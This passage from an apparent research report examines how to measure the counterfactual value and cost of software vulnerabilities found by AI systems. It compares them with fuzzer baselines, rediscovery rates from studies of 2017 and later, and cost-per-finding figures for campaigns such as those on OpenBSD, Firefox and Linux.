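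A bigger limitation is that nearly all 108 flaws have a clear path from a source to a sink, which is what this sort of analyser is designed to find. Teams that already use an analyser will also have fixed much of what it can find, so a higher share of the flaws an AI finds in their code should be ones the analyser misses. The 14% figure is therefore a better guide to web applications that nobody has scanned than to Firefox or the Linux kernel.

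### When the AI uses a fuzzer

Many AI systems run fuzzers themselves, so it isn't obvious what the AI contributed. Nearly all the AI Cyber Challenge finalists were such hybrids. The runner-up, from the security company Trail of Bits (2025), fed test cases written by a language model to two standard fuzzers. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that five of the seven systems passed their models' attack attempts to a fuzzer, including the failed ones, in the hope that small changes would make those work. Three also gave their models information from the fuzzer, such as which parts of the code it had reached. When a fuzzer alters a model's failed attempt and the program crashes, both the fuzzer and the model have contributed to finding the bug.

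The competition gives some idea of how far fuzzing can go with only a little help from a model. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and program analysis to find bugs, and used models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It scored 70.1 points for finding flaws, second only to the winner's 79.6. But the conditions suited it, because most of the flaws were artificial, every scored project came with harnesses, and several rival systems broke down partway through. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the overall scores to such breakdowns. Today's models are also much stronger than those of August 2025. Another finalist took the opposite approach, using only one basic fuzzer. In *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), its developers say they probably missed flaws by leaving out other fuzzers, such as AFL++, a successor to AFL.

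Results from that system's successor, FuzzingBrain V2, show how much the method of dividing credit matters. The system has two fuzzing layers. One runs in the background on inputs that a model suggests, and the other tests and mutates the model's attacks on specific suspicious pieces of code. The full system found 36 of 40 flaws from the competition. When Sheng and colleagues removed the targeted layer, it found only 19, but when they removed the background layer, it still found 35. The targeted layer therefore seems more important by this measure, even though the background layer triggered more of the flaws that the full system found (21, against 15 for the targeted layer).

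The background layer often found a flaw first, but the targeted layer could usually have found the same flaw a little later. Crediting whichever part triggers the crash therefore rewards speed. Removing a part shows what the system would lose without it, which is closer to counterfactual impact. Neither result shows what a fuzzer could do without AI, because a model supplied inputs to both layers. The background layer triggered seven flaws in under a minute, so an ordinary fuzzer might well have found those.

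A fair way to score a hybrid of a model and a fuzzer is to compare it with the same fuzzer running without the model for the same computing time. If the fuzzer alone finds the flaw, the AI's counterfactual impact is close to zero. If the AI wrote the harness that made the find possible, its credit depends on the baseline. It deserves full credit compared with the project's existing harnesses, but may deserve very little compared with an engineer who has a day to write new ones. Both results are worth publishing because the first baseline fits a maintainer with no time to write harnesses, and the second fits a well-funded attacker.

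Testers can compare two models in a hybrid by changing only the model. *FuzzAgent* (2026) did this with a system that builds and runs its own fuzzing campaigns. Replacing DeepSeek V3.2 with GLM-5.2 increased the number of code branches the system reached by 18% across 20 libraries. Counting the flaws found with each model would show how much of a hybrid's success comes from the model.

### A protocol for replays

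A tester who already knows the bug can easily make a fuzzer or static analyzer look weak or strong by how they set it up, so they have to make most of the setup choices before the first run.

1. **Use old versions of everything.** The software, the tool and the tool's starting inputs should all date from before the AI's find. Snyk updated its analyser after the VulnBench researchers shared their seven new flaws, and it now detects one of them. Projects also often add a crashing input to their tests once they have fixed a bug. In SQLite's case, a near copy of the crashing query might have let AFL find the flaw quickly.

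2. **Name the tools, and use more than one fuzzer.** *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) ran a simple random fuzzer and AFL++ on versions of the same ten programs. They found 24 distinct failures between them but had only four in common. The simple fuzzer found seven that AFL++ missed, even though AFL++ was the better tool overall.

3. **Limit the setup work in advance.** Extra effort doesn't always make a fuzzer stronger. When Vadayath and colleagues had a language model add hints to the code to guide AFL++, the fuzzer found 16 flaws faster and 18 more slowly. A tester who tried both settings and reported only one could reach either conclusion. A limit such as "one engineer, eight hours" prevents this and also makes the baseline realistic.

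4. **Test the existing harness and a new one separately.** The first run shows whether the project's own fuzzing would have found the flaw, and the second whether a fuzzer can find it when pointed at the right code. Whoever writes the new harness should know which function to test but should not have seen the crashing input.

5. **Run many trials, and include a flaw that the fuzzer ought to find.** If the fuzzer misses the easy flaw as well, the setup is probably broken. Twenty trials of 24 hours on one core use 480 CPU-hours. If none succeeds, the result rules out an average discovery time below about 160 CPU-hours, assuming a constant rate. If some succeed, the best estimate of the average is the total time spent, including the failed trials, divided by the number of successes. The AI should repeat its search too, since its first success may have been lucky.

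6. **Report a failure as "not found within the budget".** The report should give the budget, the tool and the harness, as in "AFL++ did not find this flaw in 480 CPU-hours with a new harness". "Fuzzers cannot find this flaw" is a much stronger claim, and it needs an argument about how fuzzers work, like the one for V8's 16-bit counter.

7. **Count a static analyser's warning only if a reviewer would have acted on it.** An analyser that flags every memory copy in a program will flag the dangerous one, but nobody will read that far. In VulnBench, Snyk Code gave 129 warnings of the types that the benchmark covers, and 89 matched a known flaw, so a reviewer would have had good reason to read them all. The pattern detectors that De Wachter and colleagues used were much noisier. In a random sample of 30 candidates from one of them, only two were worth pursuing. When the team tested its system on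 75 published flaws, it counted one as found only if the faulty function ranked among the first 25 candidates for its project. That happened for 16 of the 75, compared with about 11 expected from a random order. A stricter check would mix the relevant warning with others from the same tool, give them to a reviewer who doesn't know about the flaw, and see whether the reviewer finds it in the time allowed.

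## Evidence on whether other people or other models would have found the bug

Testers can rerun a fuzzer on an old version of a program, but they can't repeat the searches other people were making at the time. To estimate what those people would have found, researchers study rediscovery, which happens when two parties independently find the same flaw. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. It went unnoticed for years until 2014, when a Google researcher and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. If either had missed it, the other would still have found it at most a few days later.

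### Two estimates from 2017

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the think tank RAND, studied 207 exploits of the kind that governments buy, which a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They calculated the share of the stock whose underlying flaws became public over different periods. The median was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

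Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' bug records to count how many flaws at least two parties had reported. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
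| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) summarises the first estimate by Herr and colleagues, that 15–20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year. They lowered it after discovering that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own fuzzing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Less severe flaws may be rediscovered more often. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that other people had rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its data, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those at the next two severity levels.

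The two studies' results differ partly because they compare different searchers. RAND compared one private group with everybody who publishes flaws, and the two sides may have wanted different bugs and used different techniques. Herr and colleagues compared people who all report to the same company and often use similar tools. They also counted a fuzzer and an outside researcher as separate parties.

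Each method also misses some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw that is already public, so Herr and colleagues could see a second find only if it came before the patch. For open-source projects, the time before a patch may be as little as seven days, according to someone affiliated with OpenSSL. OpenSSL's records also credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders. The rates Herr and colleagues report therefore probably understate how often an unpatched flaw would be rediscovered. RAND's method cannot detect a second finder who kept quiet, so if another government had found the same flaw and kept it for its own use, RAND would have counted the flaw as not rediscovered.

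The two studies may disagree less than their headline rates suggest, because another of RAND's figures is close to Herr's. Ablon and Bogart separately estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. At a constant rate, that means about 13.5% become public each year, more than twice RAND's 5.76% and slightly above Herr's 12.7%. RAND's two figures probably differ partly because the 5.76% is a median, which a few years with many disclosures hardly affect. The 6.9-year figure also comes from a subset of 127 exploits, which excludes those in software that nobody maintains any more.

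### From a yearly rate to time gained

A rediscovery rate is more useful when converted into a delay, because we can then state the impact of a find as time gained. If the chance of rediscovery within a year is *p* and the rate stays constant, somebody else will find the flaw after an average of 1 / −ln(1 − p) years. When *p* is 12.7%, this is 1 / 0.136, or 7.4 years.

Few programs stay in use unchanged for that long, so the average overstates what users gain. If somebody will replace the faulty code in *T* years, the average time gained is the delay multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^T. The last column below uses *T* = 3. The 50% and 90% rates are invented.

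| Chance of rediscovery within a year | Average delay | Average time gained if the code has 3 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (Ablon and Bogart) | 16.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all software) | 7.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 4.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 90% | 5 months | 5 months |

The two 2017 studies imply delays that differ by a factor of four, but they give fairly similar answers for code with three years of use left. A rise to 90% would matter far more than the difference between them.

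The assumption of a constant rate fits RAND's data quite well. With an average of 6.9 years, a constant rate would make a quarter of the flaws public within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three-quarters within 9.6. Estimates made without the assumption were 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years.

A constant rate of rediscovery fits Herr's data badly. Other people had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month of the first report, but only 9.5% within three months. If the first month's pace had continued, the average delay before a second report would have been 14 months, whereas Chrome's overall rate of 10.8% implies almost nine years. The slowdown may mean only that patches arrived and people stopped reporting, in which case the shorter delay is closer to the truth. Or something, such as a new release or a conference talk, may have sent several researchers to the same code at once, in which case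 the longer delay may be closer.

Time gained also depends on how quickly the finder acts, because users gain nothing until there is a fix. If a company keeps a flaw to itself for six months, the chance that somebody else finds it in that time is about 7% at a yearly rediscovery rate of 12.7%, and 68% at a yearly rate of 90%.

### Many teams running similar models

Rediscovery rates measured before 2025 depend on how many people were searching and how they worked, and AI has changed both. If twice as many equally good, independent searchers examine the same code, a yearly rate of 12.7% rises to 24%. With ten times as many, it rises to 74%, and the average delay before rediscovery falls from 7.4 years to about nine months.

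Teams that run the same few models do not search for bugs independently. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that people who hunt with the same frontier models share blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which depends on human bug hunters, so she has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still plausible, and it implies that more teams using the same model would speed up the rediscovery of flaws the model can find but do little to uncover the rest.

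A single average rate would then be misleading. Suppose half the flaws in a program are easy for current models and have a 90% chance of rediscovery within a year, while the other half have a 2% chance. The overall rate is 46%, which the formula converts to a delay of 1.6 years. The actual average delays are five months for the first half and almost 50 years for the second. The flaws an AI developer finds probably come mostly from the first half, so even a correct average for the whole program would exaggerate their impact.

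### What "duplicate" means in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's ledger seems to offer current evidence of rediscovery. VulnCheck found two entries marked as duplicates on 8 September 2026 and more than 1,600 on 2 November. Its article gives the later count as 1,654 in the text and 1,670 in a table. The count in the text is probably right, because adding the 419 withdrawn entries gives the 2,073 duplicate or withdrawn entries that Poireault counted. Garrity took the rise as confirmation of his warning that other people would find and fix Anthropic's bugs while the company held on to them.

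The jump in duplicates reflects a correction to Anthropic's records and doesn't show that outsiders found any of the bugs. The ledger defines a duplicate as an entry that turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The company applied most of these labels in the same recount that lowered its total of direct reports.

Duplicates make up 4.4% of all 37,966 candidates and 22.5% of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger. The higher figure is the better measure of how often Anthropic repeated its own findings, because Anthropic labels duplicates only in the ledger. The ledger covers fewer than a fifth of the candidates, and nobody knows how many duplicates remain among the rest. Neither figure is a rediscovery rate in Herr's sense.

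The repeats may still be evidence of what other teams would find. If Claude models working for one company keep finding the same bugs, a second company running them on the same code would probably find many of those bugs too. Some repeats will be weaker evidence, though, because one coding mistake can cause crashes in several places and look like several bugs.

Findings that match an issue somebody else already knew about are harder to count, because Anthropic may withdraw the entry or record a separate "duplicate" verdict on the finding's own page. The 419 withdrawn entries also include findings that Anthropic retracted and entries that it replaced after editing the details.

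The most direct evidence is Garrity's 18 findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings at the time, so if the 18 were among them, about one fix in 11 came before the report. These may not all be rediscoveries, because programmers sometimes remove a flaw by rewriting the code without noticing it. RAND put such cases in a separate category. Calculating a yearly rediscovery rate from the 18 would also require knowing how long Anthropic had held each finding, including those that nobody else patched.

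Bug bounty programmes should be a better source, since they have to decide who reported each flaw first. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub has split its programme into a public and a private scheme. The flood of reports doesn't necessarily mean there are more duplicates, since many of the reports may be wrong. No 2026 duplicate rates comparable to Bugcrowd's appear to be public, either for bounty programmes or for the Linux kernel. The most useful figure would be the share of valid reports that match an earlier one, broken down by severity and by whether the reporters used AI.

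### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rediscovery rate could mean either that the flaws are very hard to find or that there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. In the second case, fixing one flaw does very little to protect users if an attacker can easily find another.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, can help tell these apart. An ecologist marks the fish in a first catch and puts them back. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Similarly, suppose one searcher finds *n*₁ flaws, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws are in both sets. If the searches are independent, the second searcher should find the same share of the first one's flaws as of all *N* flaws, so *m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*. The estimated total is then *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

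VulnBench can be used to test the formula because its true total of 108 flaws is known. Snyk Code found 89 flaws and Claude Opus 5 found 85, including 73 that both found. The formula therefore estimates a total of 89 × 85 / 73, or about 104, which is only 4% below the true total. It is less accurate for the number of flaws that neither tool found. Together the tools found 101, so the formula predicts three more, but there were seven.

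The estimate is much worse when the two searchers are similar. Tal and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 5 with the same scaffold and settings as Opus 5. It found 73 flaws, 71 of which were among Opus 5's 85. The formula gives 85 × 73 / 71, or about 87. The two models had found 87 flaws between them, so the estimate implies that none were left, but the models had missed 21.

The formula fails here because the models tended to find the same flaws. For example, if a program has 40 easy flaws and 60 hard ones, and each of two searchers has a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one, each will find 42 flaws on average. About 33 of those will be the same, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53, roughly half the true total of 100. If the searchers specialise in different kinds of flaw, their findings overlap too little and the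 estimate is too high.

A static analyser and a language model work very differently, which probably explains why that pair did well. Two teams running Claude would be more like the pair of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If they found many of the same bugs, it would mean that they search alike, and would be poor evidence that few bugs remain. On real software, testers must also remove false reports and decide which of the remaining reports describe the same bug. Anthropic's recount suggests that identifying duplicates is difficult even within one company.

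### Other models as the baseline

For an AI developer, the most relevant alternative to its model may be a publicly available one. If cheap models can find the same flaws, keeping the strongest model private does little to stop attackers from finding them.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models below the frontier on 95 published flaws that AI systems had discovered. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 in four passes. With extra context, the ten models together found 84 in forty passes. The original systems' counterfactual impact was therefore the 30 flaws that Luna missed, or the 11 that all ten models missed with extra context.

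On average, a single pass found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes, so one failed attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do. Using several models was cheaper than rerunning one. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes with Luna found 65 for $128. This supports Sprague's point about shared blind spots, although a second model seems to catch some of the missed flaws as well as a human could.

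A smaller test gave weaker results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview's public finds and told each model which file to examine. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model, found none. GPT-5.5 also found another of the study's bugs while working on a different task. Two successes out of six are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 78%. According to the study, public evidence doesn't separate Mythos Preview's ability from the effect of its scaffold and search budget. A fair comparison would give the other models the same number of attempts as Mythos Preview.

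### Recognising a bug and discovering it

De Wachter and colleagues recount that, within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a researcher named Fort reported that small and open-weight models often recognised the bugs when given the faulty functions in isolation. Fort concluded that the advantage lay in the system around the model rather than in the model.

The obvious objection is that somebody had already done the hardest part by choosing the function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them vulnerable, and a model flags 80% of vulnerable functions and 20% of safe ones. If the model is shown only the five vulnerable functions, it flags four and looks excellent. If it is run on the whole program, it flags the same four but also raises about 2,000 false alarms. A test that includes no safe code cannot distinguish this model from one that understands the bugs.

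Distinguishing faulty code from safe code is even harder when the two closely resemble each other. The small model that De Wachter and colleagues used for ranking scored a vulnerable function above a harmless one 73% of the time. This fell to 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, when the vulnerable functions were compared with their patched versions. The model's scores reflected what sort of code tends to have flaws but depended little on whether the flaw was still there.

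This objection defeats the claim that a small model alone matches Mythos Preview, but it is weaker against Fort's conclusion about systems, because software can point the model at the code. A simple program can split a project into functions and give each one to a cheap model, and other tools can then filter the answers. In one of the reproductions that De Wachter and colleagues describe, open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card found the target bug but also reported a large number of false positives. The results improved after the testers added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the code. De Wachter's own campaign combined a small model with other tools in this way, though it relied on stronger models and people to confirm its findings.

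The baseline should therefore be a complete system with the same starting point as the original search. If Mythos Preview searched a whole project, the cheaper system should get the whole project too, and its false alarms should count against it. Even then, the comparison doesn't test the choice of which project to search, because a tester replaying a known find has already picked one that contains a flaw.

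### Bug age as a sign of novelty

Reports of AI finds often mention how old the flaw was, as with the 27-year-old crash in OpenBSD. A flaw's age shows that nobody had fixed it in that time, but not that many experts had looked for it and failed.

One problem is that somebody may have already found the bug and kept it secret. RAND's study estimated that a quarter of the exploits it examined would stay secret for more than 9.5 years after their discovery. A decades-old flaw can therefore be new to the public even though an intelligence agency has been using it for years.

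A bug may also go unfound for years because nobody looked for it, as with the SQLite code that fuzzing harnesses didn't cover, or the many projects that nobody fuzzes. So surviving 27 years in OpenBSD is better evidence that a bug is hard to find than surviving 27 years in an abandoned image converter.

Old flaws are also less remarkable than they seem, because of selection. If searchers find 12.7% of the remaining flaws each year, about 26 of every 1,000 flaws introduced in the same year will still be there 27 years later by chance. A model that searches thousands of projects will find some of these, and its developer will naturally put the oldest in the announcement. The average age of everything the model found would be more informative, especially when compared with the average age of flaws that people found in the same software.

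A flaw's age also reflects how well people and tools searched in the past, while counterfactual impact depends on who would have found the flaw next. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for years when two finders discovered it within days of each other. If three other companies' models can find a 27-year-old flaw this month, its discovery has a counterfactual impact of a few weeks at most, however many experts missed it before.

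## Cost per validated finding

Finding a flaw is much less important if a rival model could find it for $50 than if the rival would need $50,000. Judging this requires knowing what each search cost, but published costs are hard to compare because some cover a single lucky run, others cover a whole campaign, and few include the time people spend checking the results.

### Five costs and three denominators

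Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a campaign into five parts. The table below simplifies their notation and adds values for an invented campaign in which everybody's time costs $150 an hour.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | Generating candidates: the model's runs, plus tools such as test machines | $14,000 |
| *N* | Number of candidates | 200 |
| *V* | Validation: reproducing candidates and removing duplicates | 1 hour for each of 200, or $30,000 |
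| *s* | Share of candidates confirmed as genuine vulnerabilities | 25%, or 50 flaws |
| *I* | Proving impact: working out what an attacker could do | 4 hours for each of 50, or $30,000 |
| *e* | Share of confirmed flaws that an attacker could exploit under stated conditions | 50%, or 25 flaws |
| *R* | Preparing the repair: tests, patches and an explanation | 3 hours for each of 50, or $22,500 |
| *M* | Maintainers' work: prioritising, reviewing and releasing the fix | 2 hours for each of 50, or $15,000 |

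Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, with separate prices for tokens read and tokens written. In the example, the model makes 1,000 runs, each reading 2 million tokens and writing 100,000. Pesoli and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Each run therefore costs $12.50, of which $10 is for reading and $2.50 for writing, and the 1,000 runs cost $12,500. Test machines add $1,500.

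The model then gives three different costs, depending on what the campaign was meant to produce:

- Cost per validated finding = (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*) = $44,000 / 50 = $880
- Cost per finding with proven impact = (*G* + *V* + *I*) / (*N* × *s* × *e*) = $74,000 / 25 = $2,960
- Cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *M*) / (*N* × *s*) = $81,500 / 50 = $1,630

A developer could also divide *G* by *N* and announce a cost of $70 per candidate.

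If checking a candidate takes *h* hours at *w* dollars an hour, then *V* is *N* × *h* × *w*, and the first formula gives a cost per validated finding of *G* / (*N* × *s*) + *h* × *w* / *s*. The second term doesn't depend on the price of the model. In the example it is $150 / 0.25, or $600, so even a free model would leave $600 of the $880. Doubling *s*, the share of candidates that turn out to be real, would halve both terms. A more accurate model can therefore be cheaper per validated finding even if each run costs several times as much.

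Validation costs much less when a program can do it. Sheng and colleagues report that FuzzingBrain V2 flagged 1,030 separate suspected flaws while searching for the 40 competition flaws. Paying a person $100 an hour to spend half an hour checking each one would have cost $51,500. The system used a second AI agent and a fuzzer instead, and its total bill was $1,785.60. This saving is mostly limited to memory errors, which a crash can confirm.

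The formulas understate the cost of AI campaigns because they count maintainers' work only on confirmed flaws. Maintainers also have to read the reports they reject, as curl's did with 40 of 45. In addition, the formulas use the same *s* for validated findings and accepted vulnerabilities. If the maintainers in the example accepted only 10 of the 50 confirmed flaws, the cost per accepted fix would be $8,150.

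### What the OpenBSD flaw cost

Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in a campaign of 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50. People have since quoted both amounts as the cost of finding the flaw, but Pesoli and colleagues explain why neither is right.

The $50 covers only the run that found the flaw. Nobody knew beforehand which of the 1,000 runs would succeed, so anyone who wanted the flaw would have had to pay for failed runs as well. The $20,000 covers the whole campaign, so counting all of it as the cost of this one flaw assigns no cost to the other findings.

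Pesoli and colleagues instead divide the campaign's cost by its findings. They take "several dozen" to mean between 24 and 48, which gives a cost per finding between $417 ($20,000 / 48) and $833 ($20,000 / 24). Both figures are upper limits on the cost of generating each finding, since the campaign cost less than $20,000. The cost of a validated finding could be higher, because Anthropic's account doesn't give the hours that people spent checking, or how many findings were duplicates or harmless.

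Those omissions could matter more than the cost of running the model. Suppose checking each finding takes half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. That adds $50 to $500 per finding and raises the total to between $467 and $1,333. If maintainers accept one finding in five, each accepted vulnerability costs about $2,300 to $6,700.

The $20,000 figure is more defensible for somebody who wanted that particular flaw. If the other findings were trivial, an attacker looking for a way to crash OpenBSD remotely would have got one useful result from the whole campaign. But $20,000 would still be a very rough estimate of the cost of finding the flaw again. One success in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, so at $20 a run the expected cost would be between about $3,600 and $800,000. The average cost per finding can be estimated much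 more precisely because the campaign produced dozens of findings.

### Reviewing 112 Firefox reports

Anthropic has not published what it spent on the model for its early-2026 search of Firefox, which led to 112 reports and 22 accepted vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues use the case to show how much review might add. They assume that an expert needs 0.5 to 2 hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour:

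- Low estimate: 112 × 0.5 × $100 = $5,600
- High estimate: 112 × 2 × $250 = $56,000

The review costs $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities, or $400 to $4,000 for each of the 14 that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla apparently regarded all 112 reports as real bugs. Dividing the same cost by 112 gives $50 to $500 per real bug, about a fifth of the cost per accepted vulnerability.

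Pesoli and colleagues guess that the model itself cost $5,000 to $20,000, which adds $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. Review could then be 22% to 92% of the combined cost, depending on which ends of the two ranges are right. They offer the calculation as a sensitivity check, and it shows that review can cost as much as the model. It doesn't show that this happened for Firefox, because nobody outside the two organisations knows how many hours review took. The calculation also leaves out any time Anthropic spent on candidates it discarded, because it starts from the reports Mozilla received.

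Proving that flaws could be exploited cost more. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, at roughly $2,000 each. Both worked only in a test browser with some security features removed, and Firefox's normal defences would have stopped them. The $2,000 figure therefore doesn't show what an exploit that works on an ordinary user's computer would cost.

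### Reported costs and what they include

The largest published cost is for OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published by OpenAI on 4 November 2026, describes an automated system that looked for ways an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine. In one run, the system validated 948 such flaws and wrote patches for them. De Wachter and colleagues give the exact cost as $1,213,430 in API credits, the price OpenAI charges for using its models, or about $1,280 per flaw, and note that OpenAI calls this an upper bound.

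In August 2025 DARPA put the average cost of a task in its AI Cyber Challenge at about $152. Other figures come from benchmarks of known flaws. For example, *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) asked AI agents for an input that would crash each of ten flawed programs.

| Search | Average cost | What the money bought | What the cost includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 on 20 web applications (Tal and colleagues) | $0.54 | A known flaw located to within two lines | One model run per application, with no human review |
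| OpenCode agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Lu and Chen) | $0.86 | An input that crashes a program known to be flawed | All ten model runs |
| FuzzingBrain V2 (Sheng and colleagues) | $49.60 | An input that triggers a known competition flaw | All 40 searches, including four that failed |
| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) | $152 | One task, which could contain several flaws | An average over tasks, including those where systems found nothing |
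| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD (Pesoli and colleagues) | At most $417–$833 | A reported finding in real software | 1,000 runs, with no human review |
| OpenAI's system on Linux | $1,280 | A flaw in real software, with a working exploit and a proposed patch | Model use for the whole process, but not the maintainers' work |

The cost per finding in the most expensive row is about 2,400 times that in the cheapest, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI's system is inefficient, because each of its results had to include a working attack on one of the most closely examined programs in the world. The cost per finding also depends on which results are counted. Bot Mutiny's account of GPT-6 Cyber reports 1,724 reproduced Linux flaws, of which 948 led to working exploits. If both numbers come from the $1.2 million run, each reproduced flaw cost about $704, and *e*, the share that proved exploitable, was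 55%.

Help Net Security reported in May 2026 that AI had found flaws in WordPress plugins, small add-ons for websites, for roughly $20 each. A typical plugin has far less code than a kernel, and often only one or two people have reviewed it. The same model could therefore find flaws for $20 each in plugins and $1,280 each in Linux.

De Wachter and colleagues' own campaign, which aimed to make searching cheap, can't go in the table because the team did not record the cost of the stronger models and human reviewers that checked the findings. The campaign ran on three desktop machines with list prices of $4,000 to $7,000 each and confirmed 187 memory errors. If the team had bought the machines for this purpose alone, the hardware would have cost $64 to $112 per finding. De Wachter and colleagues therefore treat the idea that a cheap search lowers the total cost as an untested hypothesis.

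### Why a planted flaw is cheaper to find

FuzzingBrain V2's figure of $49.60 is the cost of finding a flaw in a program known to contain one. Someone searching ordinary software also pays to search programs that contain no flaw, and doesn't know when to stop searching each one.

In Sheng and colleagues' results, the four failed searches cost about $945 of the $1,785.60 total, or $236 each, and the 36 successful ones cost about $23 each. Suppose that only one in ten ordinary programs contains a flaw the system can find, and that searching each of the other nine costs as much as one of those failures. Finding the flaw then costs nine times $236 plus $23, or about $2,150.

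The testers also gave the system the right fuzzer and memory-error detector for each flaw, whereas teams in the competition had to run searches across all the combinations. An answer key also removes most of the cost of validation, since the testers can automatically check each result against the known flaw.

The same system searched real projects on a budget of about $200 each. In 12 of them, it found 29 previously unknown flaws that maintainers confirmed and fixed. At exactly $200 for each of the 12 projects, that would be about $83 per flaw, which is closer to the competition figure than the calculation above suggests. However, Sheng and colleagues adjusted the budgets for some projects, and the $83 excludes spending on any projects where the system found nothing.

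Pesoli and colleagues also object to using known flaws because a team that knows what sort of bug it is looking for can build a scaffold around it, with special detectors and test programs. Each run then looks cheap because engineers did part of the search beforehand. The researchers want developers to report this engineering effort, along with how long an unguided search takes to reach its first useful finding. Known flaws are still a good way to compare two systems that get the same help, but a poor way to predict the cost of searching new software.

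### Where the tokens go

Agents use most of their tokens to read and reason about code. Lu and Chen analysed 200 runs, in which four agents attempted the same ten tasks under five configurations. The runs used 777 million tokens, an average of 3.9 million each. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and working out the flaw and how to trigger it took another 17.3%. The same two activities accounted for 68.7% of the obstacles Lu and Chen identified in failed runs.

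The combined share of 60.4% is more reliable than the split between the two activities. Lu and Chen used a program to label most of the agents' steps, and a review by an AI model found that the program had often mislabeled reasoning about a flaw as general reading. Correcting this raised the reasoning share from 4.8% to 17.3% but hardly changed the total. Two people then checked a random sample of steps without seeing the labels, and their agreed verdicts matched 94% of the labels.

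The scaffold had a large effect on cost. Three of the four agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Lu and Chen suspect that EnIGMA and Cybench wasted tokens because they simply cut off the older part of their working history, which may have forced the model to reread code. The experiment can't isolate this cause, since the agents differ in other ways and attempted each task only once. The results still suggest that cost per finding depends on the agent as well as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was more than ten times as expensive in Cybench as in OpenCode.

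Lu and Chen tested four published methods for making agents more token-efficient, such as compressing the history or giving the agent a map of the code. The agent remained successful at a lower total cost in only 24.4% of the comparisons. One method, PAgent, reduced the Codex agent's cost from $21.43 to $17.00 and raised its successes from eight to ten, but it made EnIGMA more expensive and reduced its successes from five to three. Lu and Chen's tool records how input reaches the suspicious code, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. It reduced costs by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without reducing their success rates.

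### Paying for a more expensive model

A more expensive model doesn't reliably find more flaws. In VulnBench, Tal and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex Security scanner with two models on the same 20 web applications. GPT-5.6 Luna matched 45 of the 108 flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol matched 34 and cost 35 times as much.

That ranking depends on the strict matching rule, which allows a report to be at most two lines off. If the limit is ten lines, Sol matches 71 flaws and Luna 61. Sol is still poor value, because it cost about $745 and Luna about $21. The ten additional flaws therefore cost about $72 each, compared with 35 cents for each of Luna's.

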